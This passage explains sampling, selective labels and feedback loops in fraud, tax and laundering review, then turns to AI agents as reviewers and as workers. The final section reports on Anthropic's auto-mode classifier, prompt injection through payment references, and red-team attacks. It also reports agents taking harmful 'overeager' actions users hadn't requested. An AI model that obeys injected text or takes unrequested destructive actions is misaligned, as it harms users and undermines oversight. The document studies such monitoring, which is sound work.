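Random samples are more practical when the problem is common, as improper payments are in Medicare. Traditional Medicare pays nearly all claims without anyone reading the patient's medical record. Each year the agency that runs it draws a stratified random sample of tens of thousands of claims and asks the doctors and hospitals for the records. Reviewers check whether each payment followed the rules. For the 2024 fiscal year, the agency estimated that 7.66 percent of the money, or about $31.7 billion, was paid improperly. If the rate by number of claims was similar, 3,000 random claims would have included about 230 improper ones, compared with the 0.3 frauds the card issuer would expect in a sample that size.

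The 7.66 percent measures improper payments, not fraud. Many of the errors are inadequate paperwork for treatment that the patient may well have needed, and a payment also counts as improper if the doctor never sends the records. The sample can also miss fraud, since a doctor who invents a treatment can invent the notes too.

Online platforms sample views instead of posts, because a post that a million people see does more harm than one that nobody opens. Facebook's first published estimate for hate speech was that 10 or 11 of every 10,000 views in the third quarter of 2020 were of posts that broke its rules. Estimating a rate of about 0.1 percent to within a tenth of its value would take a simple random sample of roughly 384,000 views. Facebook reduces the work for some kinds of violation by sampling more heavily where a violation is likely.

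Facebook found so few views of terrorist content that in 2020 it published only an upper limit of 0.05 percent of all views. Facebook has so many views that this limit still allows for a very large number of violating ones. Such figures can also fall simply because a platform has narrowed its definition of a violation.

In American lawsuits, each side has to hand over relevant documents, and companies often have too many to read. They use keywords or software to select the likely ones and discard the rest. Lawyers then do an elusion test, in which they check a random sample of the discarded documents to estimate how many relevant ones were missed.

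Even when only a small percentage of the discarded documents are relevant, they can be a large share of all the relevant documents, as a 2013 case over hip implants made by Biomet shows. The company used keywords to cut about 19.5 million documents to 3.9 million. Sampling indicated, with 99 percent confidence, that between 0.55 and 1.33 percent of the 15.6 million discarded documents were relevant, or between about 86,000 and 207,000 documents. In the whole collection, between 1.37 and 2.47 percent of documents were relevant. Taking the middle of each range, the keywords had missed about 40 percent of the relevant documents.

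The judge nevertheless refused to make Biomet start again with different software, because that could have cost millions of dollars. He had to decide whether the extra documents were worth the money, and the sample helped him estimate roughly how many there might be. A manager who sees only that 99 percent of unflagged cases are harmless could easily overlook how many harmful ones remain and whether finding them is worth the money. In the camera shop, where 99.9 percent of all orders are honest, even a rule that flagged nothing would leave 99.9 percent of unflagged orders honest.

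### When the reviewer gets the sample wrong

All these calculations assume that a reviewer recognizes a bad case when one appears in the sample. She is less likely to do so there than in the queue, because bad cases are rarer in the sample and people tend to miss things they rarely see. A fraud that got past the rule is also likely to look ordinary.

If reviewers recognize only a share s of the bad cases they see, the upper limit from a sample of n cases in which they find none becomes 3/(s × n). Wolfe's volunteers missed 30 percent of targets when targets were rarest. If the card issuer's reviewers missed the same share of frauds, its upper limit would rise from about 980 missed frauds to about 1,400. Planting known frauds among the cases reviewers check can help the issuer estimate s.

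Wrong accusations distort the estimate much more. If reviewers mistakenly call 0.5 percent of honest payments fraudulent, they will report about 15 frauds in a random sample of 3,000, although such a sample contains 0.3 on average. Scaled up, that suggests about 4,900 missed frauds instead of 100. The issuer might then lower its threshold to catch frauds that don't exist. Before scaling up, it should confirm each reported fraud independently, such as by asking the cardholder. A bank can seldom do this with suspected laundering.

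A federal court's 2018 protocol for antitrust lawsuits over chicken prices checked for mistakes by both software and human reviewers. It called for a sample of 500 documents that reviewers had judged relevant, 500 that they had rejected and 2,000 that software had excluded before anyone read them. An expert was to judge all 3,000 without knowing how each had been classified. Including the 500 rejected documents would let the lawyers find out whether reviewers were missing relevant ones, which they could not learn by sampling only the software's discards.

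Random checks also burden the people they select. Calling an honest cardholder takes a minute, but a benefit recipient whose name comes up in a draw may have to produce a year of payslips, and a random tax audit is more burdensome still. An agency can limit this by first checking the records it already holds and contacting people only when those records leave a doubt.

### What American rules require

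In April 2026, the three federal banking regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk and withdrew a 2021 statement on how it applied to anti-money-laundering systems, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance calls for "outcomes analysis", which compares a model's predictions with what happened. A bank can do this for an unflagged transaction only if someone investigates it, but the guidance doesn't mention below-the-line testing or specify how many unflagged cases to sample.

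The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* also leaves out many of the rules that fill exception queues, because it excludes "deterministic rule-based processes" that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. It probably wouldn't cover a rule that flags three cash deposits in three weeks, but it probably would cover a risk score built from past cases. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents, although the regulators plan to ask for comments on how banks use them. In November 2026 the OCC issued a framework for examiners who review banks' use of what it calls "super intelligence", but Newsroom America reports that the framework sets no new expectations for banks.

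The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticize even those banks for ignoring it. They can still act if poor control of a model leads to a violation of the law or an unsafe practice. A bank can therefore skip the tests without breaking the guidance, and it faces consequences only if someone later discovers what it missed. Fixing the problem then may cost far more than testing would have. Bank of America must work with a third party to find suspicious transactions it failed to detect, according to The Straits Times' *US fines Bank of America US$1.2b for anti-money laundering violations*.

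The new text is somewhat flexible on independence. It says that the quality of validation depends on the rigor of the work and not on the bank's organization chart, but it still calls for critics with enough independence and standing to get a model changed. U.S. Bank's arrangement would fail both tests. The OCC told the bank in 2008 that it had not properly validated its monitoring software, and in 2010 that the person who had since validated it was not independent because he was responsible for the system.

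New York's rule, known as Part 504, is stricter because it is a regulation and covers simple rules as well as models. The text as of March 2024, which Justia reproduces, requires state-regulated institutions to test their monitoring end to end, before and after putting it into use. They must document their thresholds and the assumptions behind them, and keep analyzing whether those still make sense. They must also identify every source of relevant data and check that all of it reaches the monitoring system, which addresses the kind of gap that below-the-line testing can't find.

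Part 504 doesn't prescribe a sample of unflagged cases either. But if an institution finds that part of its monitoring needs material improvement, it must document the problem and its plans to fix it, and keep those records available for the state's inspectors. If a New York bank's test showed that a third of the cases below its alert threshold warranted a report, the bank would have trouble arguing that its monitoring didn't need material improvement. It would still have to document what it had found even if it stopped the test, as U.S. Bank did.

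## When reviewers' decisions retrain the flagging model

A case that nobody reviews can also distort the next version of the flagging rule. If the rule is a statistical model, its developers periodically retrain it on past cases labeled, for example, "fraud" or "harmless". Many of these labels come from reviewers, who mostly saw cases the previous version flagged.

### What a model learns from reviewed cases

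Researchers call labels selective when the true outcome is known only for cases that someone chose to examine. For each bank customer, let Y be 1 if she is laundering money and 0 if she isn't. Let X be the facts about her in the bank's records, and let D be 1 if somebody reviewed her and 0 otherwise. The bank learns Y only when D is 1. D depends on the score, which the software calculates from X, and on things that people noticed but didn't record, such as a customer's nervousness at the counter.

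The bank wants to know P(Y=1 | X), the chance that a customer with these records is a launderer. Training on known outcomes instead gives P(Y=1 | X, D=1), the chance among customers whom somebody picked out, as *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out. The two are related by

P(Y=1 | X) = P(D=1 | X) × P(Y=1 | X, D=1) + P(D=0 | X) × P(Y=1 | X, D=0)

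and the bank has no data on the last factor, the chance among customers nobody reviewed.

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 customers each deposit $15,000 in cash in a month. Tellers refer the 100 who seem nervous, and investigators find 20 launderers among them. Nobody investigates the other 900, who include nine launderers. The true rate is 2.9 percent, but a model trained only on the reviewed customers will learn that 20 percent of such depositors are launderers. If the developers add the other 900 to the training data and label them "harmless", it will learn 2 percent. Collecting ten times as much data in the same way would not correct either figure.

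The same problem arises in medicine, where doctors give the definitive test mainly to patients who already seem ill. Medical researchers have studied it as verification bias since at least 1983. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on predicting acute heart disease from electrocardiograms, cites evidence that the missing outcomes distort both the training data and the tests of the finished model. A bank that tests its model only on reviewed customers may therefore get an excellent result for a model that does badly on everybody else.

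The missing outcomes vary by business. A lender learns whether people repay only if it lent to them, while the camera shop mainly doesn't learn how the orders it canceled would have turned out.

### A loop with two groups of customers

Suppose a bank has 10,000 customers who run cafés and 10,000 who run restaurants, and 200 in each group launder money. Its staff can review 3,000 customers a year. They choose customers at random within each group and always reach the right verdict. In the first year they review 2,000 cafés and 1,000 restaurants, perhaps because of an old café scandal, and find 40 launderers among the cafés and 20 among the restaurants.

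Each year the bank retrains its model on the previous year's records and uses the scores to divide the next 3,000 reviews. The table shows the average result for four ways of doing this, with cafés listed first. All figures are invented.

| How the bank divides the next reviews | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the launderers found | 2,000 / 1,000 | 2,000 / 1,000 | 2,000 / 1,000 | 2,000 / 1,000 |
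| In proportion to the square of that number | 2,000 / 1,000 | 2,400 / 600 | 2,824 / 176 | 2,988 / 12 |
| In proportion to the launderers found plus 40 more in each group named by the police | 2,000 / 1,000 | 1,714 / 1,286 | 1,592 / 1,408 | 1,539 / 1,461 |
| In proportion to the share of launderers among reviewed customers | 2,000 / 1,000 | 1,500 / 1,500 | 1,500 / 1,500 | 1,500 / 1,500 |

In the first row, the model counts unreviewed customers as harmless, so cafés score 0.4 percent and restaurants 0.2 percent. The gap stays the same, and every year the reviewers find twice as many launderers in cafés as in restaurants, which seems to confirm the scores.

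The gap grows in the second row because the bank concentrates its reviews on the higher scores. A flagging threshold concentrates them more abruptly. If the threshold lay between the two scores, then from the second year on the bank would review only cafés.

Police tips slowly close the gap in the third row because they don't depend on whom the bank reviewed. In the last row, the bank divides the launderers it found by the number of customers it reviewed, gets 2 percent for both groups, and closes the gap at once. This works only if the bank reviews enough customers from each group and they are typical of that group. If the bank in the second row switched to this method after year 4, it would have data on only 12 restaurants. There is a 78 percent chance (0.98¹²) that none of the 12 is a launderer, in which case the model would score all restaurants at zero.

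### Runaway patrols

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues showed in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) that a small real difference between groups can make the loop much worse than it is when the groups are equal. They used an urn of colored balls to model software that sends a police officer to one of two areas each day. Each ball stands for a past incident in the area of its color. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols that area. If he finds a crime, he adds another ball of the same color.

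When two areas have equal crime rates, the long-run share of patrols is random and depends on the balls in the urn at the start, so the software never learns that the areas are alike. If an officer has a 10 percent chance of finding a crime in one area and an 11 percent chance in the other, he eventually patrols only the second.

Residents' crime reports reduce this effect but don't remove it. Suppose one area has twice as much crime as the other, and the software gives equal weight to residents' reports and officers' discoveries. Under Ensign and colleagues' formula, the quieter area ends up with about 27 percent of patrols, even though it has a third of the crime.

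They also simulated patrols in two neighborhoods of Oakland, California, using police records and estimates of drug use. One neighborhood had the most recorded incidents in the city, 609, and the other, chosen at random, had seven. The second had about 1 percent of their combined police records but 39 percent of their combined estimated drug use. When the urn model learned only from officers' discoveries, it eventually sent every patrol to the first neighborhood.

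Ensign and colleagues propose discarding discovered crimes in proportion to how often police patrol an area. If police go to an area 90 percent of the time, the software ignores 90 percent of the crimes they discover there. When they filtered the data this way for PredPol, a commercial program, its predictions fluctuated around the correct shares. However, they demonstrated both the problem and the remedy in simulations where officers and residents detect crime at its true rate, and they warn that the remedy may not work without that assumption.

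In an exception queue, reviews correspond to patrols and outsiders' complaints to residents' reports. Complaints give a card issuer some protection from the feedback loop, because defrauded cardholders complain whether or not the issuer flagged the payment, but they give much less to a bank looking for money launderers.

### Hurried and late verdicts

When reviewers label a case incorrectly, their mistake becomes training data for the flagging model. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) calls it unrealistic to assume that investigators label every transaction correctly.

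Suppose a bank has 1,000 alerts about cafés and 1,000 about money transfers, with 80 launderers in each group. Reviewers read the café files carefully and find all 80. They are short of time when the transfer alerts arrive, so they find 20 and close the other 980. In the records, 8 percent of the café alerts are marked as laundering, but only 2 percent of the transfer alerts are. If the bank flags anything above 3 percent, the retrained model will stop flagging such transfers because the hurried reviewers missed 60 launderers.

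Testing the new model against the same records wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the 60 missed launderers are labeled harmless in them. The model would even seem better, since it raises fewer alerts and misses no known launderer. The bank could instead label quickly closed alerts "unknown" and have somebody else carefully review a random sample of them. This takes time, which an overloaded bank doesn't have, but a sample of a few hundred would probably show that the 2 percent was far too low.

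Verdicts also arrive at different speeds. A reviewer can dismiss an alert in a minute, while a cardholder may not notice a fraud for weeks. If every missed fraud takes 20 days to surface and the shop retrains its model on the last 30 days of data, two-thirds of the missed frauds in that data are still labeled "harmless". A trick that thieves began using two weeks ago would appear in the data as honest orders. In consumer lending, the delay can be 12 to 36 months, according to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026).

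The shop could wait until the labels are complete, but then its model would always be out of date. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues described this problem for card fraud in 2015. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes a system with a small, fixed number of alerts a day that trains two models. A "feedback" model learns from recent alerts that investigators have checked, and a "delayed" model learns from older transactions. The system combines them in a weighted average:

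score = w × feedback score + (1 − w) × delayed score

If the feedback model gives a payment 0.8, the delayed model gives it 0.3 and the feedback model's weight, w, is 0.6, the combined score is 0.6. A higher w helps the system respond to new fraud tactics, but it also gives more influence to a model trained only on the few payments investigators checked. Keeping the models separate stops the much larger set of old transactions from outweighing the recent ones.

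Software that monitors incoming data for changes can't fully replace the missing verdicts. It can detect that orders look different, for example because more come from abroad, but without labels it can't detect that fraud has become more common among orders that look the same as before.

### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Before a bank replaces a model, it would like to know whether the new one is better. Courts have a similar problem with software that predicts which defendants will fail to return to court if a judge releases them before trial, because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have come back.

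*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) proposed a way around this called contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. In an invented example, a court assigns 1,000 defendants at random to each of two judges. The lenient judge releases 900, and 180 of them fail to appear. The strict judge releases 700, and 120 fail to appear. The software ranks the lenient judge's 900 released defendants by risk, and researchers remove the riskiest 200 to match the strict judge's release rate. If 90 of the remaining 700 failed to appear, the software's failure rate is 9 percent of the 1,000 defendants, compared with the strict judge's 12 percent. The researchers don't have to guess any outcomes, because all 900 defendants were actually released.

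The method can't show what would happen if the software released 950 people, because no judge released that many. It also requires random assignment of cases to judges, since otherwise the lenient judge may have had easier cases.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied the same kind of decision in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017). They concluded that machine learning can be valuable, but only if researchers compare it fairly with what judges would otherwise have done. They also noted that judges may care about more than the outcome the software predicts, so a judge who jails a low-risk defendant may be pursuing another aim rather than predicting badly.

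A bank could use contraction if it randomly assigned alerts to analysts who escalate different shares of them. But the comparison would cover only flagged customers, because even the most suspicious analyst never sees the others.

When no comparison is available, an organization can still calculate a range for the possible error rate. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls trying to evaluate lending software as a graduate student. He could check the software where it was stricter than the loan officers, but not where it would have lent to people they refused. Suppose the software would lend to 600 applicants, and the officers lent to 500 of them, of whom 25 defaulted. Nobody knows whether the other 100 would have defaulted. The software's default rate is therefore between 4 percent (25 of 600), if none of them would have, and 21 percent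 (125 of 600), if all of them would have.

D'Amour was commenting on a 2025 paper by Ben-Michael and colleagues, who suggest a randomized trial in which people make all the decisions but only some of them see the software's advice. The trial can measure exactly how much the advice improves or worsens people's decisions. It gives only a range for how well the software would perform alone, but that range is narrower than one from comparing the software with either group separately.

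Differences between reviewers can also improve training. If analysts are somewhat inconsistent, they occasionally investigate a customer they would normally ignore, and the model gets a label it would otherwise lack. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* finds in a theoretical model that this inconsistency can reduce the bias a machine learns from people, but removes it completely only under extreme conditions. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses systematic differences between decision-makers for the same purpose and calls the assumptions needed for an exact answer "overly strong". Deliberately sending some cases to review is more reliable than depending on differences between reviewers.

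### Weighting and its limits

An organization that knows each case's chance of review can weight its training data the way it would weight a risk-weighted sample of unflagged cases. In the first year of the café example, the bank reviewed one café in five and one restaurant in ten. Each of the 40 launderers it found in cafés therefore counts as five, and each of the 20 in restaurants counts as ten, which gives the correct total of 200 for each group.

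Weighted estimates become erratic when the chance of review is small. With 12 reviews among 10,000 restaurants, finding one launderer gives an estimate of 833, and finding none gives an estimate of zero. Capping the weights makes the estimate steadier but brings back some of the bias. Weighting also fails if the recorded chance of review is wrong. If tellers refer nervous customers and nobody records the nervousness, the bank will treat the 100 people they referred as typical of all 1,000.

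### What the US tax agency pays for random audits

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) chooses most of the returns it audits because it suspects an error, but it has also audited about 15,000 randomly selected returns a year. For these random audits, it samples some groups of taxpayers more heavily than others and checks each return almost line by line. It uses the results to estimate how much tax people fail to pay and to train a risk score called the Discriminant Function, which helps it choose returns for ordinary audits.

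*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022), a study done with the IRS, reports that the agency bases its audit-selection score on random audits and doesn't feed the results of ordinary audits back into it. This keeps the model from being retrained on cases it flagged, but it also means the agency can't use ordinary audits to improve the model. Random audits also burden many honest taxpayers, and the IRS had been conducting fewer of them.

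Henderson and colleagues tested whether one set of audits could do both jobs. They treated the random audits from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population, so they knew the audit result for every return. Each year, a selection method picked 600 of more than 10,000 returns and received their results a year later.

| How the method chose returns | Unpaid tax found | Bias of its estimate | Spread of its estimate | Audits that found under $200 |
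|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted amount | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predicted amount plus a bonus for uncertainty | $42.4 million | 15.3% | 9.4% | 38.6% |
| Mostly highest predicted, some at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| At random, with higher chances for riskier returns | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Entirely at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

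The bias is the average difference between the estimate of average unpaid tax and the true figure, and the spread is how much the estimate varied between repeated runs. The first four methods found similar amounts of tax, with overlapping margins of error, while purely random selection found less than a third as much.

Always choosing the returns with the highest predictions did not lead to a runaway feedback loop, which is encouraging, but the experiment had favorable conditions. Every method started with two years of random audits, the mix of returns changed from year to year, and the predictions were so imprecise that even the top choices were quite varied. A bank whose records contain only its own past alerts would start in a worse position.

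The fourth method groups returns with similar predictions, draws more often from the riskier groups, and picks at random within each group. Every return has a known chance of selection, so weighting gives an estimate that is right on average. The estimates vary widely, though, because a few returns that were unlikely to be selected get a lot of weight. A rough combination of bias and spread puts the typical error at about 31 percent, compared with 15 percent for random selection and 10 percent for the third method. The third method might suit an agency that wanted the smallest typical error, but nobody can measure its bias outside an experiment, and Henderson and colleagues consider estimates without a guarantee against bias unacceptable for many public purposes.

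The method with the uncertainty bonus audited more high earners than the first method but didn't find more tax. Exploration is useful when a model is uncertain because it has seen too few similar cases. Predictions for high-income returns may also have been uncertain because the amounts vary so much, and more audits don't remove that variation.

The IRS gives up fairly little by exploring because tax errors are common. Even with random selection, nearly half of the audits in the experiment found at least $200. The card issuer's random checks would find far too few frauds to train a model, so it would do better to use its spare reviews on suspicious groups that it rarely checks.

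Exploration can also be dangerous when outcomes are missing because the cases were refused. To learn whether its automatic cancellations are right, the camera shop would have to ship some orders it thinks are fraudulent. If 80 percent of those orders were fraudulent, the shop would lose £7,200 on average by shipping ten £900 cameras. A court could hardly justify releasing dangerous defendants at random to improve its data.

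### Race and the choice of what to predict

When one group gets far more reviews than another, a feedback loop is only one possible cause. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) used about 148 million returns for 2014 to estimate that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The IRS doesn't record race, so the researchers estimated it from names and neighborhoods and checked the method against voter records.

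Most of the disparity arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low- and middle-income workers. Ordinary audits couldn't explain it because they reveal errors only on the returns the agency selected. Elzayn and colleagues therefore used 71,878 random audits from 2010 to 2014 to simulate other ways of choosing which of these claimants to audit, while keeping the total share of audits the same.

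| Whom the agency audits first | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual selection in 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest true overclaims of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted total of unpaid tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest true total of unpaid tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

If the agency looked for the most unpaid tax from any source, it would audit Black claimants less often than others. The claimants who owe the most unpaid tax are people who hide business income, and they are disproportionately not Black. Black claimants more often make mistakes about which children they may claim, which leads to overclaimed credits. Elzayn and colleagues therefore attribute much of the disparity to the agency's decision to prioritize overclaimed credits.

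Prediction errors widen the gap between the two groups. The gap would be 1.08 percentage points if the IRS knew the true overclaims, but it is 1.75 with predictions. One possible reason is that the birth records the IRS uses to check claims more often lack the father's name for children claimed by Black taxpayers.

The exact selection rules are confidential, so this explanation relies partly on simulations and public documents. Still, it shows that better training data wouldn't be enough, because even a model that predicted overclaimed credits perfectly would select Black claimants more often. Changing the target would raise the cost per audit, since auditing a claimant with substantial business income costs about $370, compared with $23 for others. Elzayn and colleagues estimate that the additional tax found would far exceed the additional cost.

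Random selection also can't correct for what auditors are unable to find. Henderson and colleagues note that even these intensive audits may give an inaccurate picture of high earners. A model trained on the audit results would learn to treat some well-hidden income as nonexistent.

### Cases with no chance of review

As with random samples, weighting can't help when a group has no chance of review. To evaluate a model exactly, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) assumes that every kind of case has some chance of selection and that, among cases with the same recorded facts, selection is unrelated to the true outcome. If people act on information missing from the records, the paper can give only a range of possible answers, and only for certain error measures.

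*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes using people's judgment to fill in missing labels. If experts consistently leave one kind of case alone, the developers label those cases harmless and use observed outcomes for the rest. This may be reasonable when experienced staff have looked at such cases and seen no reason to act. At TD Bank, however, investigators consistently left most domestic transfers alone because the monitoring system never showed them those transfers, so a model trained this way would have learned to treat them as safe.

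## AI agents as reviewers and as the workers reviewed

A bank whose analysts are too busy to read their alerts properly can now give some of the reviewing to a language model. This software can read a customer's file and write a reasoned verdict on it. Other companies give language models the worker's job, using them as AI agents that carry out tasks by themselves, for example by changing files, running programs or sending messages. People then have a new kind of case to review.

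### Letting a model clear the alerts

In a hypothetical example, a bank gets 1,000 money-laundering alerts a month, 80 of them suspicious. A language model closes 700, including six suspicious ones, and passes the other 300 to the analysts. The analysts still get 74 of the 80 suspicious cases, which make up about 25 percent of their queue instead of 8 percent. With more time for each case and fewer harmless ones to read, they will probably overlook fewer launderers.

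The bank can easily report that software closed 70 percent of its alerts without a person, but finding the six mistakes is harder. Comparing the model's verdicts with analysts' past verdicts on the same alerts won't reveal them if hurried analysts made the same mistakes.

To count the misses, the bank has to review a random sample of the closed alerts. A sample of 100 would have about a 40 percent chance of including none of the six. A bank that wants credit for using AI effectively under FinCEN's proposed rule should need the number of misses more than the 70 percent figure.

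### People and software on the same commands

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, directly compares human reviewers with an AI reviewer. Until August 2026, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, by default asked the user for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approved 97 percent of these requests. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless, but they rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code submitted for approval.

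Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", a problem closely related to alarm fatigue, which arises when users have to approve actions by hand. In auto mode, a classifier checks each action instead of the user and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed at outside systems. The agent then usually tries something safer or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand again.

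Anthropic tested the change on 1,053 paid testers, who thought they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. The classifier did equally well throughout.

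The gap is too large to dismiss, though Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers worked in a practice environment, where a mistake would have had no consequences for them. The experiment also covered only dangerous commands, so it didn't measure false alarms. The classifier does somewhat worse against other kinds of mistakes. Anthropic says elsewhere that it catches roughly 83 percent of "overeager" actions before they happen.

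For many users, the realistic alternative was no review. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and 62 percent of users had at some point switched off the checks or turned off prompts for a type of command.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions where users approved actions by hand and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and another model graded the harm.

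Unlike a fraud score based on amounts and country codes, a language model reads text that the suspect may have written. This makes it vulnerable to prompt injection. A launderer could put a sentence in a payment reference in the hope that the model will treat it as an instruction. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to try 720 such attacks on agents in auto mode, which uses a classifier, and none succeeded. But only 0.09 percent of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without the classifier, so the test shows little about what the classifier added.

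### Mistakes that two reviewers share

A second reviewer helps only with cases that the first one gets wrong and the second gets right. Let m be the share of bad cases that each reviewer misses, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. The share that both miss is

m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

If two checks each miss 10 percent of errors, together they miss 1 percent when the correlation between their misses is 0, 5.5 percent when it is 0.5, and 10 percent when it is 1. A manager who multiplies the two miss rates is assuming that the correlation is 0.

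Models that learned from the same data are likely to have a high ρ. In an earlier example, a bank's flagging model learned from hurried verdicts to ignore some launderers' transfers. If the bank trains a language model on the same verdicts and uses it to check the flagging model, the language model will tend to clear the same transfers, and the bank may take the two models' agreement for confirmation. Buying the second model from another company may not help much if the bank then trains that model on the bank's own records.

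A model that checks another model's work can miss errors that both learned from the same training data. Suppose an agent writes a program that charges customers twice if they press a button twice, because similar programs in its training data have this fault. A reviewing model trained on those programs may not flag it. The reviewer would be more likely to catch the fault if it had independent evidence, such as the result of pressing the button twice.

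Anthropic's experiment suggests that people and software also make some of the same mistakes. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers caught six of those, but they would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's. Some commands were probably hard for anyone to recognize as dangerous. Adding the testers' six catches to the classifier's would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

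### Twice as many changes to review

When agents do the work, its volume can grow faster than the number of people who can check it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' output, measured in pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before the company merges it into its product.

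The researchers had records of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 with at least three active months, pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total volume of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people who reviewed them grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

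| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| A human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Percentages show only part of the change because there were about 310 pull requests afterward for every 100 before. Human reviewers commented on about 65 of those 310, up from 39, so they were doing more real reviewing than before. But about 99 got no human review, up from 11.

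The company's quality figures changed little. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change, known as reverts, fell slightly, while the share that the company merged fell from 91 to 85 percent. He and colleagues claim only that quality did not drop suddenly, not that review had kept up.

A high merge rate doesn't show that review works, because a reviewer who approves everything also produces one. The revert rate can mislead too, because developers revert a change only after somebody notices a fault and decides that undoing the change is the best remedy. If fewer people read the code, they may notice fewer faults. Growth in the number of changes also lowers the measured rate when reverts come later than the changes they undo. Suppose 1,000 changes in March lead to 20 reverts in April, when developers make 1,300 changes. Dividing the 20 by April's total gives about 1.5 percent instead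 of 2. Some faults never lead to a revert, such as code that works but is hard to modify a year later.

Developers might also repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. He et al. estimate that bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold and new features 2.1-fold. They could not tell whether the extra fixes were for old faults or new ones. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature, which is mildly reassuring.

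Reviewers at this company seem to have reviewed all code less thoroughly, and they did not approve AI-written code more readily than other code. After the announcement, pull requests that the company attributed to AI drew about 9 percent more human comments than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. They also took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to a decision.

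*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests a quarter and found that human comments per thousand lines fell for both AI-assisted and other code. People reviewed AI-assisted changes less often, typically by 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally, so a few very active contributors probably caused it. In open-source projects, where outsiders can propose changes, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79 percent of merged changes made by people with AI help had received no review or comment from anyone else. These projects mostly rely on volunteers for review, whereas a company can require its employees to review one another's work.

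AI developers have the same shortage. Human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

### From approving to interrupting

Before auto mode became the default, experienced users were already giving up step-by-step approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent act without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns, up from 5 percent. A turn is the work the agent does from when it starts until it next stops.

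In military terms, these users moved from being in the loop to being on the loop. Anthropic plausibly reads the extra interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. But users most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it missing technical information (32 percent), or because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 percent). A user who interrupts to save time is paying attention to the work, but not necessarily to its dangers. Users who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from others from the start.

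Interrupting works only if the user is watching. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, but in early January 2026 one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, long enough for a user to start doing something else. Among agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on highly complex ones. Anthropic had Claude classify the actions and could not see every safeguard its customers used, so human involvement may be higher than these figures.

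An agent can also stop on its own to ask a question. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks, and more often than users interrupted it. This makes the agent a little like Taylor's assistant. But the ability to stop and ask doesn't help when an agent has misread its instructions and shows no sign of uncertainty.

### Steps that look harmless one at a time

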